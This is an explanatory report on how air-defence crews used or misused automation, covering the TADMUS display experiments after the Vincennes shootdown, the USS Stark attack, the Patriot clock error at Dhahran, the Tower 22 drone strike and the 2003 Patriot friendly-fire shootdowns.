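About twelve items of data bear on an aircraft's identity and intent, so an officer following four aircraft has to keep nearly 50 values up to date in memory. The consoles showed only current values, so to notice a descent an officer had to remember, for example, that track 7022 had been at 14,000 feet a minute earlier, read its current altitude of 10,000 feet, and subtract, perhaps while checking two or three other tracks in the same minute.

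A single altitude reading is also often ambiguous. Officers generally considered aircraft above 20,000 feet no threat and aircraft below 10,000 feet a possible threat, but many aircraft fly between those altitudes. In that range, whether an aircraft is climbing or descending can be more informative than its altitude. Iran Air Flight 655 was in that range when the Vincennes fired.

### What each part of the display was for

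The designers' main remedy was to keep an aircraft's recent history on the screen. Their track profile plotted the selected aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship and replayed its path each time an officer selected the track. It also outlined the range of the aircraft's weapons and the ship's own, so officers did not have to remember those ranges or ask for them.

On such a display, Flight 655 would have appeared as a line rising from 4,000 feet at 40 nautical miles to almost 13,000 feet at 10. One of the more likely explanations for the false report of a descent is that someone mistook falling ranges for falling altitudes. That mistake would have been harder to make with range and altitude on separate axes.

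A second panel, the track summary, replaced the old character readout. An arrow beside the altitude showed whether the aircraft was climbing, descending or level, so officers no longer had to compare two readings. Admiral Crowe had suggested something similar after the shootdown. The air-warfare adviser on the Vincennes had not checked the readout in front of him, and an arrow would have helped him only if he had looked at it. He might have been more willing to check an arrow, because it is quicker to read than a pair of numbers.

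The response manager was a timeline of planned actions, such as warning an aircraft by radio, set against the distances at which the crew should take them. It addressed another weakness from the baseline experiment, in which officers forgot whether they had already warned an aircraft or how it had responded. A row of buttons along the bottom of the screen showed the highest-priority tracks. The buttons moved as priorities changed, to catch the attention of an officer who had become fixed on one aircraft.

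The module aimed most directly at mistaken identity was the "basis for assessment". It listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a track as a threat, a non-threat or unknown, along with what evidence was missing and what an officer had to assume to accept the assessment. For example, calling an aircraft a threat might mean assuming that it carried a weapon, which the captain could check by sending a friendly aircraft to look. The designers hoped that the list would counter confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes, and the habit of sticking to a first assessment. On the Vincennes, such a list could have shown the civilian transponder code, the climb and the absence of radar emissions as evidence against the "F-14" label.

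Morrison and colleagues decided that the system should not filter or heavily process the data and should leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers. One reason was that officers would find a tool easier to use if it supported the way they already thought. Hutchins and colleagues added that designers cannot foresee every situation and that automated aids lack an experienced person's common sense and ability to adapt. They thought existing combat systems were suited to all-out war but less so to crowded coastal waters, where an approaching pilot might be attacking, harassing the ship or unable to hear its warnings.

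The system still automated some judgements. A simple algorithm selected which tracks appeared on the priority buttons, and the system generated the threat assessment before listing the evidence for and against it. An officer who relied too much on the ranking could overlook a dangerous aircraft that the algorithm had ranked low. Officers who tried the display asked to be able to override both the priorities and the threat assessments.

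### Eight teams, with and without the display

Morrison and colleagues tested the display with eight teams of expert officers. Each team worked through four crowded peacekeeping scenarios in the simulator, two with the ordinary consoles alone and two with the new display added. This gave 32 runs and let the researchers compare each team's performance with and without the display. They varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition.

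Researchers asked each team at set moments which tracks mattered most, and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the new display named significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through the scenarios. By the last check, teams with and without it did about equally well, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious by then. Recognizing them earlier still gives a captain more options.

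Teams with the display were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. The researchers had predicted that these teams would wait longer before taking provocative actions, such as issuing radio warnings or pointing a fire-control radar at an aircraft, but found no difference in how many tracks the teams warned or illuminated. Several of the experts argued that this was a poor measure, because a captain who understood the situation might rightly decide not to provoke an aircraft. If so, the number of warnings cannot be used to judge whether the display helped.

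The teams' communications suggest that they were using the information on the display. Teams with the display talked less overall and exchanged significantly less basic sensor data. About a fifth of all messages served to clear up confusion, and with the display, fewer of these concerned an aircraft's speed and height, its IFF replies and emissions, or its identity. Questions about where a track was on the map or how it had responded to a warning did not drop, and the tested version of the display did not help with either of these. If the teams had improved only because they were trying harder with new equipment, questions of every kind would probably have fallen.

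The officers rated the display's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7. Observers checked once a minute and found them attending to it in 66% of checks. The officers disliked one panel, a set of coloured squares showing how closely a track matched known threats. The designers dropped that panel from the later version and added a built-in map.

Eight teams are too few to give a precise estimate of any benefit. The researchers also lacked the resources to test the modules separately, so the improvement may have come mostly from the altitude history, the priority list, or having everything in one place. Officers used the track summary, track profile and response manager most, and the evidence list less.

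Morrison and colleagues also did not report how many friendly or neutral aircraft the teams wrongly engaged with and without the display. They say the evidence list makes such mistakes less likely, but they base this on the list's purpose and on officers' ratings. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the display would help a crew notice and resist an attack than that it would have stopped the Vincennes from firing.

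### Teaching the computer to judge like an officer

Experienced Navy personnel considered the algorithm for assessing and ranking threats too simple, which led to further studies, summarised in Liebhaber and Feher's *Air Threat Assessment* (2002). The participants had served at sea in air-defence jobs for an average of three and a half years. The researchers identified 18 clues that the participants used to judge aircraft, though each typically used between 6 and 13. The six most important were, in order, where the aircraft came from, its IFF mode, intelligence reports, altitude, distance from an air corridor and radar emissions.

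Participants began with a template, a set of expectations for a type of aircraft such as an airliner or a fighter. Liebhaber and Feher found no evidence that participants switched to another template when the data conflicted with the first. Participants fitted the conflicting data into the template they had, and in about 36% of cases they offered an explanation for the mismatch. One conflicting item among the top six could change how threatening they thought the aircraft was, but they didn't change their minds about what type it was.

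The researchers turned these findings into a set of rules that computed a threat rating. The computed ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced participants, which leaves about half of the variation unexplained but was within the range of disagreement among the participants. However, this only tests agreement with officers, who can all make the same mistake. As the Vincennes crew understood the situation, five of the six leading clues suggested an attack: the airfield, the supposed military IFF reply, the intelligence warnings, the reported descent and the distance from the centre of the corridor. Only the lack of radar emissions counted against it. A computer that weighed the clues as officers do would have reached much the same answer from those inputs, but it would have had the advantage of reading the altitude directly from the track.

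Liebhaber and Feher recommended showing a threat rating as high, medium or low, because officers felt that a number implied too much precision for such a judgement. They also wanted to display the rating's history and to list clues beside the track. They repeated several earlier recommendations, including one to show base rates. A crew that knew how many airliners crossed the Gulf each day might have been slower to treat an unexplained track as a fighter.

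Designers can also misjudge what crews want to see. Markert, Knapp and Reynolds (1996), in *Information Detail and Display Concepts for Critical Decisions in Ballistic Missile Defense*, gave soldiers and design engineers a paper version of a screen for THAAD, an Army missile-defence system then in development. Each person had 20 seconds to choose the three most important of ten items and cross out the three least useful. In a scenario with new intelligence about the enemy's missiles, at least 60% of the soldiers chose the priority of each threat as important, while the engineers placed it among the least important items. The study was small, but both groups judged the same screen.

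### Three-dimensional views and richer symbols

A three-dimensional display looks like an obvious solution if altitude is hard to judge from a flat map. Earlier experiments had found that realistic 3D icons helped people judge it. *Building Situation Awareness* (Winters, Hildebrand and colleagues, 2002) reported a test with a far more crowded picture of nearly 300 tracks in and around the Arabian Gulf. Most of the 45 participants were serving in the Navy.

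Nine people used the 3D view. The other 36 used flat maps, half with colour-coded versions of the Navy's traditional symbols and half with richer symbols that also showed what kind of ship or aircraft each track was. The altitude task was to find every airliner over water below 25,000 feet. In the 3D view, a vertical line connected each aircraft to the surface. People using the 3D view took 80 seconds on average, against 91 to 113 seconds for the flat displays, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only nine people in the 3D group, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

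In another task, participants searched for friendly aircraft that had failed to answer an encrypted IFF query. The 3D group took 54 seconds, about a third longer than people using comparable flat displays. Winters and colleagues suspected that overlapping icons and vertical lines had cluttered the picture. They had not let participants change the viewing angle, though doing so might have helped.

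The richer symbols had a much clearer effect, cutting the time needed to find oil tankers from 86 to 35 seconds and the time needed to count suspected fighters from 30 to 17 seconds. Participants could see the answer on the map without opening a text readout for every track. Realistic 3D icons did not give the same benefit, partly because one reconnaissance plane looked like a fighter, which led three of the nine people in the 3D group to count too many fighters.

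These findings have limited bearing on the Vincennes. The tracks did not move, so participants never had to notice that an aircraft was climbing or descending. The symbols were also correct by design. A crew can read a detailed symbol quickly whether or not it is right, and on the Vincennes the large screens showed a clear but mistaken "F-14" label. When a track's identity is doubtful, a crew also needs to see how strong the evidence for the label is.

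### What reached the ships

It is unclear whether the Navy ever installed the TADMUS display on its ships. The display was still the subject of a master's thesis in September 1998, Schmorrow's *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress*. Some of the programme's work was on training instead. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris described a self-paced computer trainer that taught tactical decision-making. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned to study the display and training together.

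Accounts from 2002 suggest that ships had not changed much. According to Liebhaber and Feher, a typical combat information centre had more than 20 consoles with up to eight different interface formats, and crews wrote critical data by hand on a whiteboard or notepad. Text readouts were still standard. Winters and colleagues reported that the Aegis readout had about 14 lines for each track. They also said that most tactical displays in service or planned for Navy ships used colour-coded symbols, and some used 3D icons.

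### Explanations from AI systems

The evidence list was an early form of what AI researchers now call explanation, which means showing a user why a system produced its output. It is not yet known whether explanations from a modern AI system would help an air-defence crew, and results from air traffic control give reason for caution. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025) reports that earlier explanations, often based on researchers' intuitions about what users need, had produced no better results than giving no explanation. The TADMUS designers, by contrast, began by studying officers at work.

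In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Procter, De Ath and colleagues had controllers watch two types of AI agent direct simulated air traffic. In preliminary findings, the controllers said that seeing how the agents made decisions helped to some extent and was essential for trust. But their trust also depended on whether they could understand the explanations during live work and whether they judged the agents' actions professionally competent.

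A Canadian project is closer to the Navy's problem. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (2026), Schulze, Gallant and colleagues asked 35 people, mostly students, to classify simulated ships as friendly, uncertain or suspect without AI help. Participants were right about 81% of the time. Their errors tended towards the less threatening label, and they missed between a quarter and two-fifths of the suspect ships, depending on the scenario. The researchers plan to add an AI aid that learns from experts' decisions and estimates how reliable its own advice is in each situation. They then plan to test whether that estimate helps people decide when to rely on the aid.

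## Attacks that were not stopped: USS Stark, Dhahran and Tower 22

In May 1987, the year before the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, an Iraqi fighter hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship never fired a shot. An operator had silenced a missile alarm because it went off too easily, and the captain said he kept an automatic gun out of automatic mode for fear of hitting harmless aircraft. Both are examples of under-reliance on automation.

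Two later failures had other causes. In 1991, a Patriot computer at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, searched for an incoming missile in the wrong place and never displayed it. In 2024, an attacking drone appeared on one screen at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, while the crew was watching another.

### Eleven minutes on the Stark's radar

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation of the Stark attack. The public version of his report (U.S. Navy, 2018) omits his opinions but gives his findings minute by minute. The Stark was posted in international waters that evening to watch for aircraft. Soon after 20:00, an American radar plane picked up an Iraqi Mirage about 200 nautical miles away, and the ship received the Mirage's track by data link. Captain Glenn Brindel told his tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, to watch it closely.

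The ship's own radar did not show the jet until 20:58, after Brindel asked why it was missing and a petty officer reached over a colleague's shoulder to change the range setting. The first missile struck 11 minutes later.

At 21:02 the petty officer told Moncrief that the jet would pass within four nautical miles of the ship. A minute later, with the jet 43 nautical miles away, he asked permission to send the standard radio warning. Moncrief answered, "No, wait." At 21:05 the jet turned straight towards the ship, and nobody noticed. At 21:07 the pilot fired his first Exocet, a radar-guided anti-ship missile, from 22.5 nautical miles.

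Moncrief saw the change of course only then. He sent for the captain, whom the crew could not reach, and ordered the warning. It went out at 21:08, about the time the pilot fired again. A lookout called "missile inbound" over the ship's telephone circuit, and the message reached the combat information centre, but nobody there passed it to Moncrief. The second missile hit 20 to 30 seconds after the first.

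Most of the equipment that could have warned or protected the ship was not ready:

| Equipment | Purpose | State during the attack | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLQ-32 receiver | Detect a missile's radar and sound an alarm | Sound switched off | The operator said it went off too easily |
| Phalanx gun | Shoot down missiles at close range | Standby throughout | The captain feared hitting harmless aircraft, and the operator had left the room |
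| Chaff launchers | Scatter metal strips to decoy a missile's radar | On "safe" until about a minute before impact | The crew expected the jet to fly past |
| STIR fire-control radar | Lock on to a target for the ship's weapons | Standby | Nobody tried to use it until the jet was in its blind zone |
| Automatic tracker for the search radar | Follow aircraft without an operator | Broken | The ship had not reported the fault |

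The account of the blind zone comes from Navy Matters' *USS Stark Lessons* (2025), a blog post based on the 1997 book *Missile Inbound*. The officer who ordered the radar to track the jet did not know the zone existed. Brindel blamed this on the absence of the technician who would have told him.

That technician also operated the Phalanx. He had gone to the toilet at 20:50 with a senior technician's permission and had not returned, but neither Moncrief nor the officer supervising the room knew he had left. Nobody was operating the weapons console either, because one officer was covering two jobs. When that officer finally went to sit at it, the ship's second-in-command was in the chair, waiting to talk to Moncrief about administrative matters, and had to get up.

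### An alarm that went off too easily

The SLQ-32 compares the radar signals it picks up with a library of known types, and it should have recognised the small radar in an Exocet's nose. In a 1988 analysis, the U.S. Naval Institute reported that the main operator had turned off the audible missile warning because it sounded too often and distracted him from analysing other signals. The Navy's released findings do not mention this.

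On an ordinary watch, when every alarm was false, silencing them did no harm and let him do the rest of his job better. But it also meant that he would learn of a real missile only if he was looking at the right part of his screen at the right moment. An audible alarm is meant to alert someone who is busy with something else, and the Naval Institute suggested that he was distracted for a moment while answering Moncrief.

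It is unclear whether the alarm would have sounded. Neither of the two SLQ-32 operators saw a missile symbol, which specialists told the Naval Institute was very hard to mistake. The library entry for the Exocet may have been wrong or out of date, a problem the Navy admitted. Shortly before impact, an operator did report a radar locking on to the ship, but the crew took it for the Mirage's. According to Navy Matters, it was probably the first missile's radar. If so, the equipment had detected the missile, and the crew misread the signal.

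Dyess's master's thesis, *Operator Task Analysis of a Shipboard Electronic Warfare System* (1992), discusses the Stark and the Vincennes among the incidents that suggested the system needed improvement. Dyess tested new symbols, display formats and input devices for the console. These could make warnings easier to notice but would not reduce the false warnings that the Stark's operator had complained about.

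### Keeping the gun out of automatic

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that can fire 3,000 rounds a minute at a missile within about a mile of the ship. An Exocet flying at 600 miles an hour covers that mile in six seconds. That is too little time for an operator to approve firing, so the gun is useful only if the crew has already put it in automatic mode.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Brindel told reporters three days after the attack that he normally kept the Phalanx in manual mode, because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. He said the crew was switching it to automatic when the first missile exploded. Sharp found that the Phalanx had been in standby throughout the attack and that nobody had switched it even to manual.

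The captain's fear had some basis, since Iraqi aircraft flew over American ships every day. But it was a poor reason to leave the gun off that evening, when the crew expected the Mirage to pass four nautical miles away, well beyond the gun's range. Industry sources quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* also questioned his reasoning, because a crew could program the gun to search only for objects moving at missile speed.

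Most of the other precautions could not have hurt a friendly pilot, including sending the radio warning earlier, arming the chaff launchers and turning the ship. Fear of hitting a friendly aircraft therefore explains the crew's handling of the gun better than it explains their failure to take the other precautions.

### Three hundred and thirty earlier flights

The crew had grown used to Iraqi jets. By the Naval Institute's count, Iraq had flown 330 such missions in nine months, hitting 40 ships, none of them American. Crews on the American radar planes labelled these aircraft "strike support" rather than "hostile". Moncrief and his team assumed this one would fly past harmlessly too. They had organised themselves to collect data for the report a ship had to file after warning off an aircraft.

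A long run without an accident is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If all 330 flights had passed an American ship, each with the same independent chance, p, of a mistaken attack, the probability of seeing no attack would be (1 − p)³³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.9%. The record was therefore compatible with a risk of nearly 1 in 100 per flight, or about one attack every three months at the rate Iraq was flying. Many of the flights never came near an American ship, so the evidence was even weaker than this calculation suggests.

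Briefers had also warned the Stark's officers that an indiscriminate attack on an American ship was a significant danger, although a deliberate one was unlikely. In the days before the attack, the officers received intelligence messages reporting that Iraqi jets were hunting ships farther south than usual.

Three days earlier, the crew of the destroyer USS Coontz had reacted differently when a Mirage on the same kind of flight came within 39 miles. They asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship side-on so that its weapons could be aimed at the jet, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The jet never turned towards the Coontz, and nobody was hurt. American crews in the Gulf were commonly used to such flights, but that did not prevent them from taking simple precautions.

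The Stark's crew had also come to depend on radar planes and data links to monitor the airspace. The Naval Institute describes newly arrived officers absorbing the view that these sources were sufficient. They trusted them too much and made too little use of their own ship's alarms and weapons.

Brindel gave another reason for restraint in a 1988 interview, reprinted in Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012). He said that in about 1985 a radar plane had passed on false information and an American warship had nearly shot down an Iranian 747 full of pilgrims, and that senior officials then drilled the story into every captain in the Gulf. The Navy could not immediately confirm the story. But the rules of engagement did not require Brindel to wait for the first shot. They required captains to take all possible measures to protect their ships and stated that the force did not intend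 to absorb a first attack.

Brindel gave that interview the day after the Vincennes shot down the airliner. He thought the attack on the Stark had probably influenced Captain Rogers's decision to fire. If he was right on both points, an earlier near-miss with a different airliner had made captains more reluctant to fire, and the deaths on the Stark then made them less reluctant.

### Could the Stark have stopped the missiles?

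The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes Sharp's conclusion that the Stark's combat system, properly used, could have defended the ship without it having to take the first hit. The House Armed Services Committee concluded more cautiously that the crew could not have ruled out a hit, but that an earlier warning and a turn would have made one less likely.

Brindel disagreed with Sharp. In a letter described in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, he acknowledged deficiencies in the watch but argued that the main cause was radars and electronics that did not work as advertised. A Navy exercise in the Caribbean gave his argument some support. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Frigate Reportedly Failed Exocet Test*, a frigate of the Stark's class failed several times to detect and fully defend itself against drones imitating Exocets,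 while other classes of ship succeeded.

The Phalanx might not have helped even in automatic mode. The missiles came from about 30 degrees off the bow, close to the limit of the gun's field of fire, and the ship held a steady course throughout. Cox (2018), in *No Higher Honor*, writes that the ship's own structure was blocking the gun and that the absence of the gun's operator made little difference. The gun also had a wiring fault, and the crew had not test-fired it for eight weeks. The crew would have had to turn the ship as well as switch modes to use the gun well.

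Chaff launched at the last moment might still have drawn off the second missile, as the Naval Institute suggested, but it would probably have saved fewer lives than the Institute implied. The Institute blamed the second missile for the deaths. Sharp's team found that the first did more damage because it carried burning propellant deeper into the ship, even though its warhead failed to explode.

The evidence that the crew under-used its automation is strong, but it is much less certain that the automation would have saved the ship. The crew could have sent a warning without automation at 21:03, when the petty officer first asked to send one. The pilot might then have learned that he was approaching an American warship four minutes before he fired.

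### A third of a second at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 other people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit protecting the nearby air base, did not fire.

The cause was an error in how the computer measured time. In GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), auditors working for the US Congress checked the Army's explanation against the computer's program. When the radar first detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where it should appear next. The computer then processed only the echoes from a small region, called the range gate, around that point. If it found an object there, it confirmed a Scud and began tracking, but if the gate was in the wrong place, it discarded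 the Scud's echo.

The prediction depended on the Scud's speed and the time of the last detection. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so after an hour it read 36,000. The computer multiplied this count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds, as bad.technology's *Patriot Missile Floating-Point Bug Misses Incoming Scud, 28 US Soldiers Killed* explains.

Computers store numbers in binary, where one tenth never ends, just as one third never ends in decimal. It begins 0.000110011001100 and goes on repeating. The Patriot's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, had room for only 24 bits. GAO's figures fit a register with 23 bits after the point and one left over for the sign. The smallest step such a register can record is 1/2²³, or 1/8,388,608. One tenth equals 838,860.8 of those steps, so the computer kept 838,860 and dropped the remaining 0.8:

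error per tick = 0.8 ÷ 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds

After 100 hours, the clock had ticked 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 times:

total error = 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.3433 seconds

A third of a second matters because a Scud is so fast. GAO says the range gate shifted by 687 metres as a result, which implies a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere it gives the speed as about 3,750 miles an hour, or 1,676 metres per second, which would shift the gate by about 575 metres. At either speed, the Scud was far outside the gate.

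This explanation has a gap. A prediction depends on the interval between two times, so if both were wrong by a third of a second, the errors would almost cancel. The full error can have mattered only if the computer was comparing an inaccurate time with a more accurate one, and GAO does not explain how that happened.

GAO lists how the error grew. The system would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%. The percentages for 48 and 100 hours are linear extrapolations from GAO's figures.

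| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift (metres) | Shift of range gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

### A target the crew never saw

The crew's screens showed no sign of the error. Orr (1991), summarising an *Aviation Week* article in the online post *Patriot info*, says the system did not recognise the Scud as a target it could engage and so did not display it, even though others had alerted the crew by voice and data. According to the article, the cause was an unusually fast Scud that exceeded limits in the software. A faster Scud would have shifted the gate further, but on GAO's figures the clock error alone was enough to cause the failure.

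An operator needed a track to refuse a launch, change a label or order the system to fire. Even if the crew had fully believed the outside warning, they would have had nothing on the console to select. Neither closer human control of Patriot nor a more sceptical operator would have helped. Restarting the computer, which took only 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero, but the crew had to know before a Scud was on its way that they needed to restart it.

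The Army had enough information to tell its crews how long a Patriot could run before it started losing Scuds. Israeli crews had recorded data from their own Patriots and reported a 20% shift after eight hours, and the data reached the Patriot Project Office in Alabama on 11 February. Because the error grew in proportion to time, a simple calculation would have shown that the limit was about 20 hours. Army officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and released a software correction on 16 February, but they did not do this calculation.

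On 21 February the office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and offset the target. It said new software was coming but did not specify how long a run was too long. Officials told GAO they had assumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose targets, so they saw no need for more detail.

The message did not give crews a number of hours or an instruction to restart. They could also have read "offset" to mean that a target would appear slightly off-centre, rather than not at all. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived, so its last restart was no later than the day of the message. An order to restart every few hours would probably have kept the battery working. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

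Patriot's designers had assumed short running times because they expected the system to defend Europe against aircraft and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in fixed positions, on alert for missiles day and night. American commanders had declined to attach portable data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down, so the Army relied on Israeli recordings to discover the problem.

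Over-reliance might describe the Project Office, which trusted the system to work well enough until the new software arrived, but not the crew, who had no way to judge its reliability after 100 hours. In 2003, Patriot crews faced the opposite problem when the computer displayed friendly aircraft and wrongly labelled them as threats.

### Two drones at Tower 22

Tower 22 was a small American base in Jordan, near the Syrian and Iraqi borders, with about 350 troops. On 28 January 2024, a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia hit its living quarters before dawn, killing three soldiers and wounding dozens more.

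The first explanation was mistaken identity. The next day, Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, reported preliminary accounts from two unnamed American officials. They said the crew might have mistaken the low-flying attacker for an American drone that was returning to the base at the same time, and that this was why nobody tried to shoot the attacker down.

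A second explanation appeared within about a week. UAS Vision, relaying the Washington Post, reported an initial military assessment that the base had probably failed to detect the drone because it was flying so low. The base also had no weapon that could shoot down a drone, and relied on electronic systems meant to disable a drone or disrupt its path.

The Army's later investigation, which the Washington Post obtained under freedom-of-information law, supports neither explanation in its original form. Stars and Stripes (2025) gives the sequence. At 5:30 the operations centre was watching an American drone finish a surveillance flight. A minute later, the screen pinged and showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The crew and a powerful surveillance camera were following the American drone as it landed. At 5:35 there was a sound like a lawn mower, and then the attacking drone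 hit.

The base had therefore detected the attacker, and the screen showed it as unknown rather than friendly. RedState's *Investigation of Drone Attack on US Base in Jordan Reveals Complacency* (2025), a commentary on the findings, quotes the investigators as describing a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". The returning drone contributed by holding the crew's attention, but nothing in these accounts shows that anyone looked at the unknown object and decided it was American.

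The crew had reason to be alert because shortly after 4:00, about 90 minutes before the strike, the base received a report that a militia-linked Telegram channel had posted about plans for a drone attack. According to the Iran Times (2025), investigators concluded that the attack was most likely preventable and blamed failures ranging from complacency and indecision to negligence.

The crew might have been able to prevent the strike without a missile. In the four minutes or so between the ping and the impact, they could have turned the camera, tried the electronic defences and woken people to take cover. Even if those defences had failed, an alarm could still have saved some of the soldiers in the living quarters.

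Commanders above the base were responsible for its lack of better equipment. Ammon News' *Report reveals failures behind attack on U.S. base in Jordan* says Army Central, the Army's headquarters for the Middle East, had denied the base's request for an air-defence system. The Army disciplined four officers, whom the investigators did not name. Responsible Statecraft found it hard to reconcile the investigators' finding that the base's leaders failed to appreciate the risk with reports that the base had been refused better defences and radar months earlier.

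False alarms may have contributed here too. RedState reports that operators often could not tell birds from drones on their screens, and that higher command had refused a request for a better radar. A crew that sees many birds labelled "unknown" has good reason to expect the next unknown to be a bird, and may stop checking. This would be under-reliance much like that of the Stark's operator, but without anyone having to switch anything off. However, the press accounts describe a crew absorbed in a landing and do not mention anyone dismissing the ping as a bird, so on that evidence Tower 22 was mainly a failure of attention.

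## Patriot in Iraq, 2003: crews that accepted the computer's wrong labels

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly jets and killed three airmen. On 23 March a Patriot computer labelled a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions, and the crew fired at it. An American F-16 pilot later fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his jet. Then, on 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 after several crews had seen what looked like an Iraqi ballistic missile on their screens. Unlike the crew at Dhahran, the crews who shot down the two jets had a target on their screens, but it had the wrong label and they had a minute or less to notice.

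Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and its crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The label therefore mattered more than usual, because a crew could fire at a track labelled as a missile but was meant to leave one labelled as an aircraft to others.

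Two soldiers worked the consoles in each battery's shelter. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe a tactical control officer, who identified tracks and decided whether to engage, and an assistant, who helped with track information and fired the missile. The consoles showed friendly tracks in green, unknown tracks in amber and hostile tracks in red.

### A Tornado with the profile of a missile

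The Tornado, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The missile struck at 02:48 local time, at 17,938 feet, just after the pilot began to descend. It killed both men instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry, which had the jet's data recorder, its wreckage and witness statements from both countries.

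Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar, descends as it gets close, and carries no transponder. A jet descending roughly towards the battery can look much the same if its transponder isn't replying. The Board found that the Tornado met the computer's criteria for a hostile missile as it began its descent towards the airfield.

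The criteria were easy to meet because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and every type they allowed for widened the range of flight profiles that counted as a missile. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They queried its IFF, got no reply and fired. The computer had already used the lack of an IFF reply in choosing the label, so the crew's query gave them no new evidence. They followed their rules of engagement for self-defence, but the Board considered those rules too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

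### Faults in IFF on both sides

The ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 IFF before the engines started and found it working. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft also reported no problem. But the Board found no firm evidence that the jet had answered any IFF query during the mission. It thought the most likely cause was a power failure that might not show up in the cockpit.

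The Board rejected the claim, made in some early news accounts, that the dead airmen were to blame for not switching the transponder on. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, and the Board concluded that he had not turned the system off by accident or on purpose.

The battery also had an IFF problem. Its Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using in Iraq. The Board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. How much more likely depends on what had failed in the jet. If only Mode 4 had failed, a Mode 1 reply could have shown the crew that the target was an aircraft, but if the whole transponder had lost power, the jet would not have answered a Mode 1 query either. No reply from the jet was recorded all night, which fits a complete failure better.

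### One minute, without the wider picture

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery that had proper voice and data links. The Board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that the computer fired without a person. The Board judged that the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly jet with a broken IFF if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace.

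The crew had about a minute to decide. The Board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have changed the label as the jet's flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had no training in spotting false alarms. If the missile had been real, they could have lost their radar by waiting.

The Tornado's crew had no way to know that they were in danger. They followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base, but the planners had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were or which way their missiles pointed. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) passed on a report that the jet missed a zone set aside for friendly aircraft, but the Board's finding is better supported. The crew thought their IFF was working, so they had no reason to use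 the procedure for returning with a failed one.

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation concluded that a transponder failure led the system to misidentify the jet, and that the crew had not been negligent. The British Board agreed about the transponder and about the crew's compliance with their rules, but it also listed the classification criteria, the rules themselves, the training, the missing communications and the airspace planning as contributory factors. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin gave Parliament a similar account, citing the wide criteria and weak rules as well as the failed IFF transponder (Caplin, 2004). A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, but correcting some of the other factors might have saved it too.

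### An American pilot fires on a Patriot

The next day, 24 March, a ground radar locked on to an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile and damaged the radar. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* gives this account from a Central Command spokesman. Nobody was hurt because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the Patriot battery, an official explained in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003).

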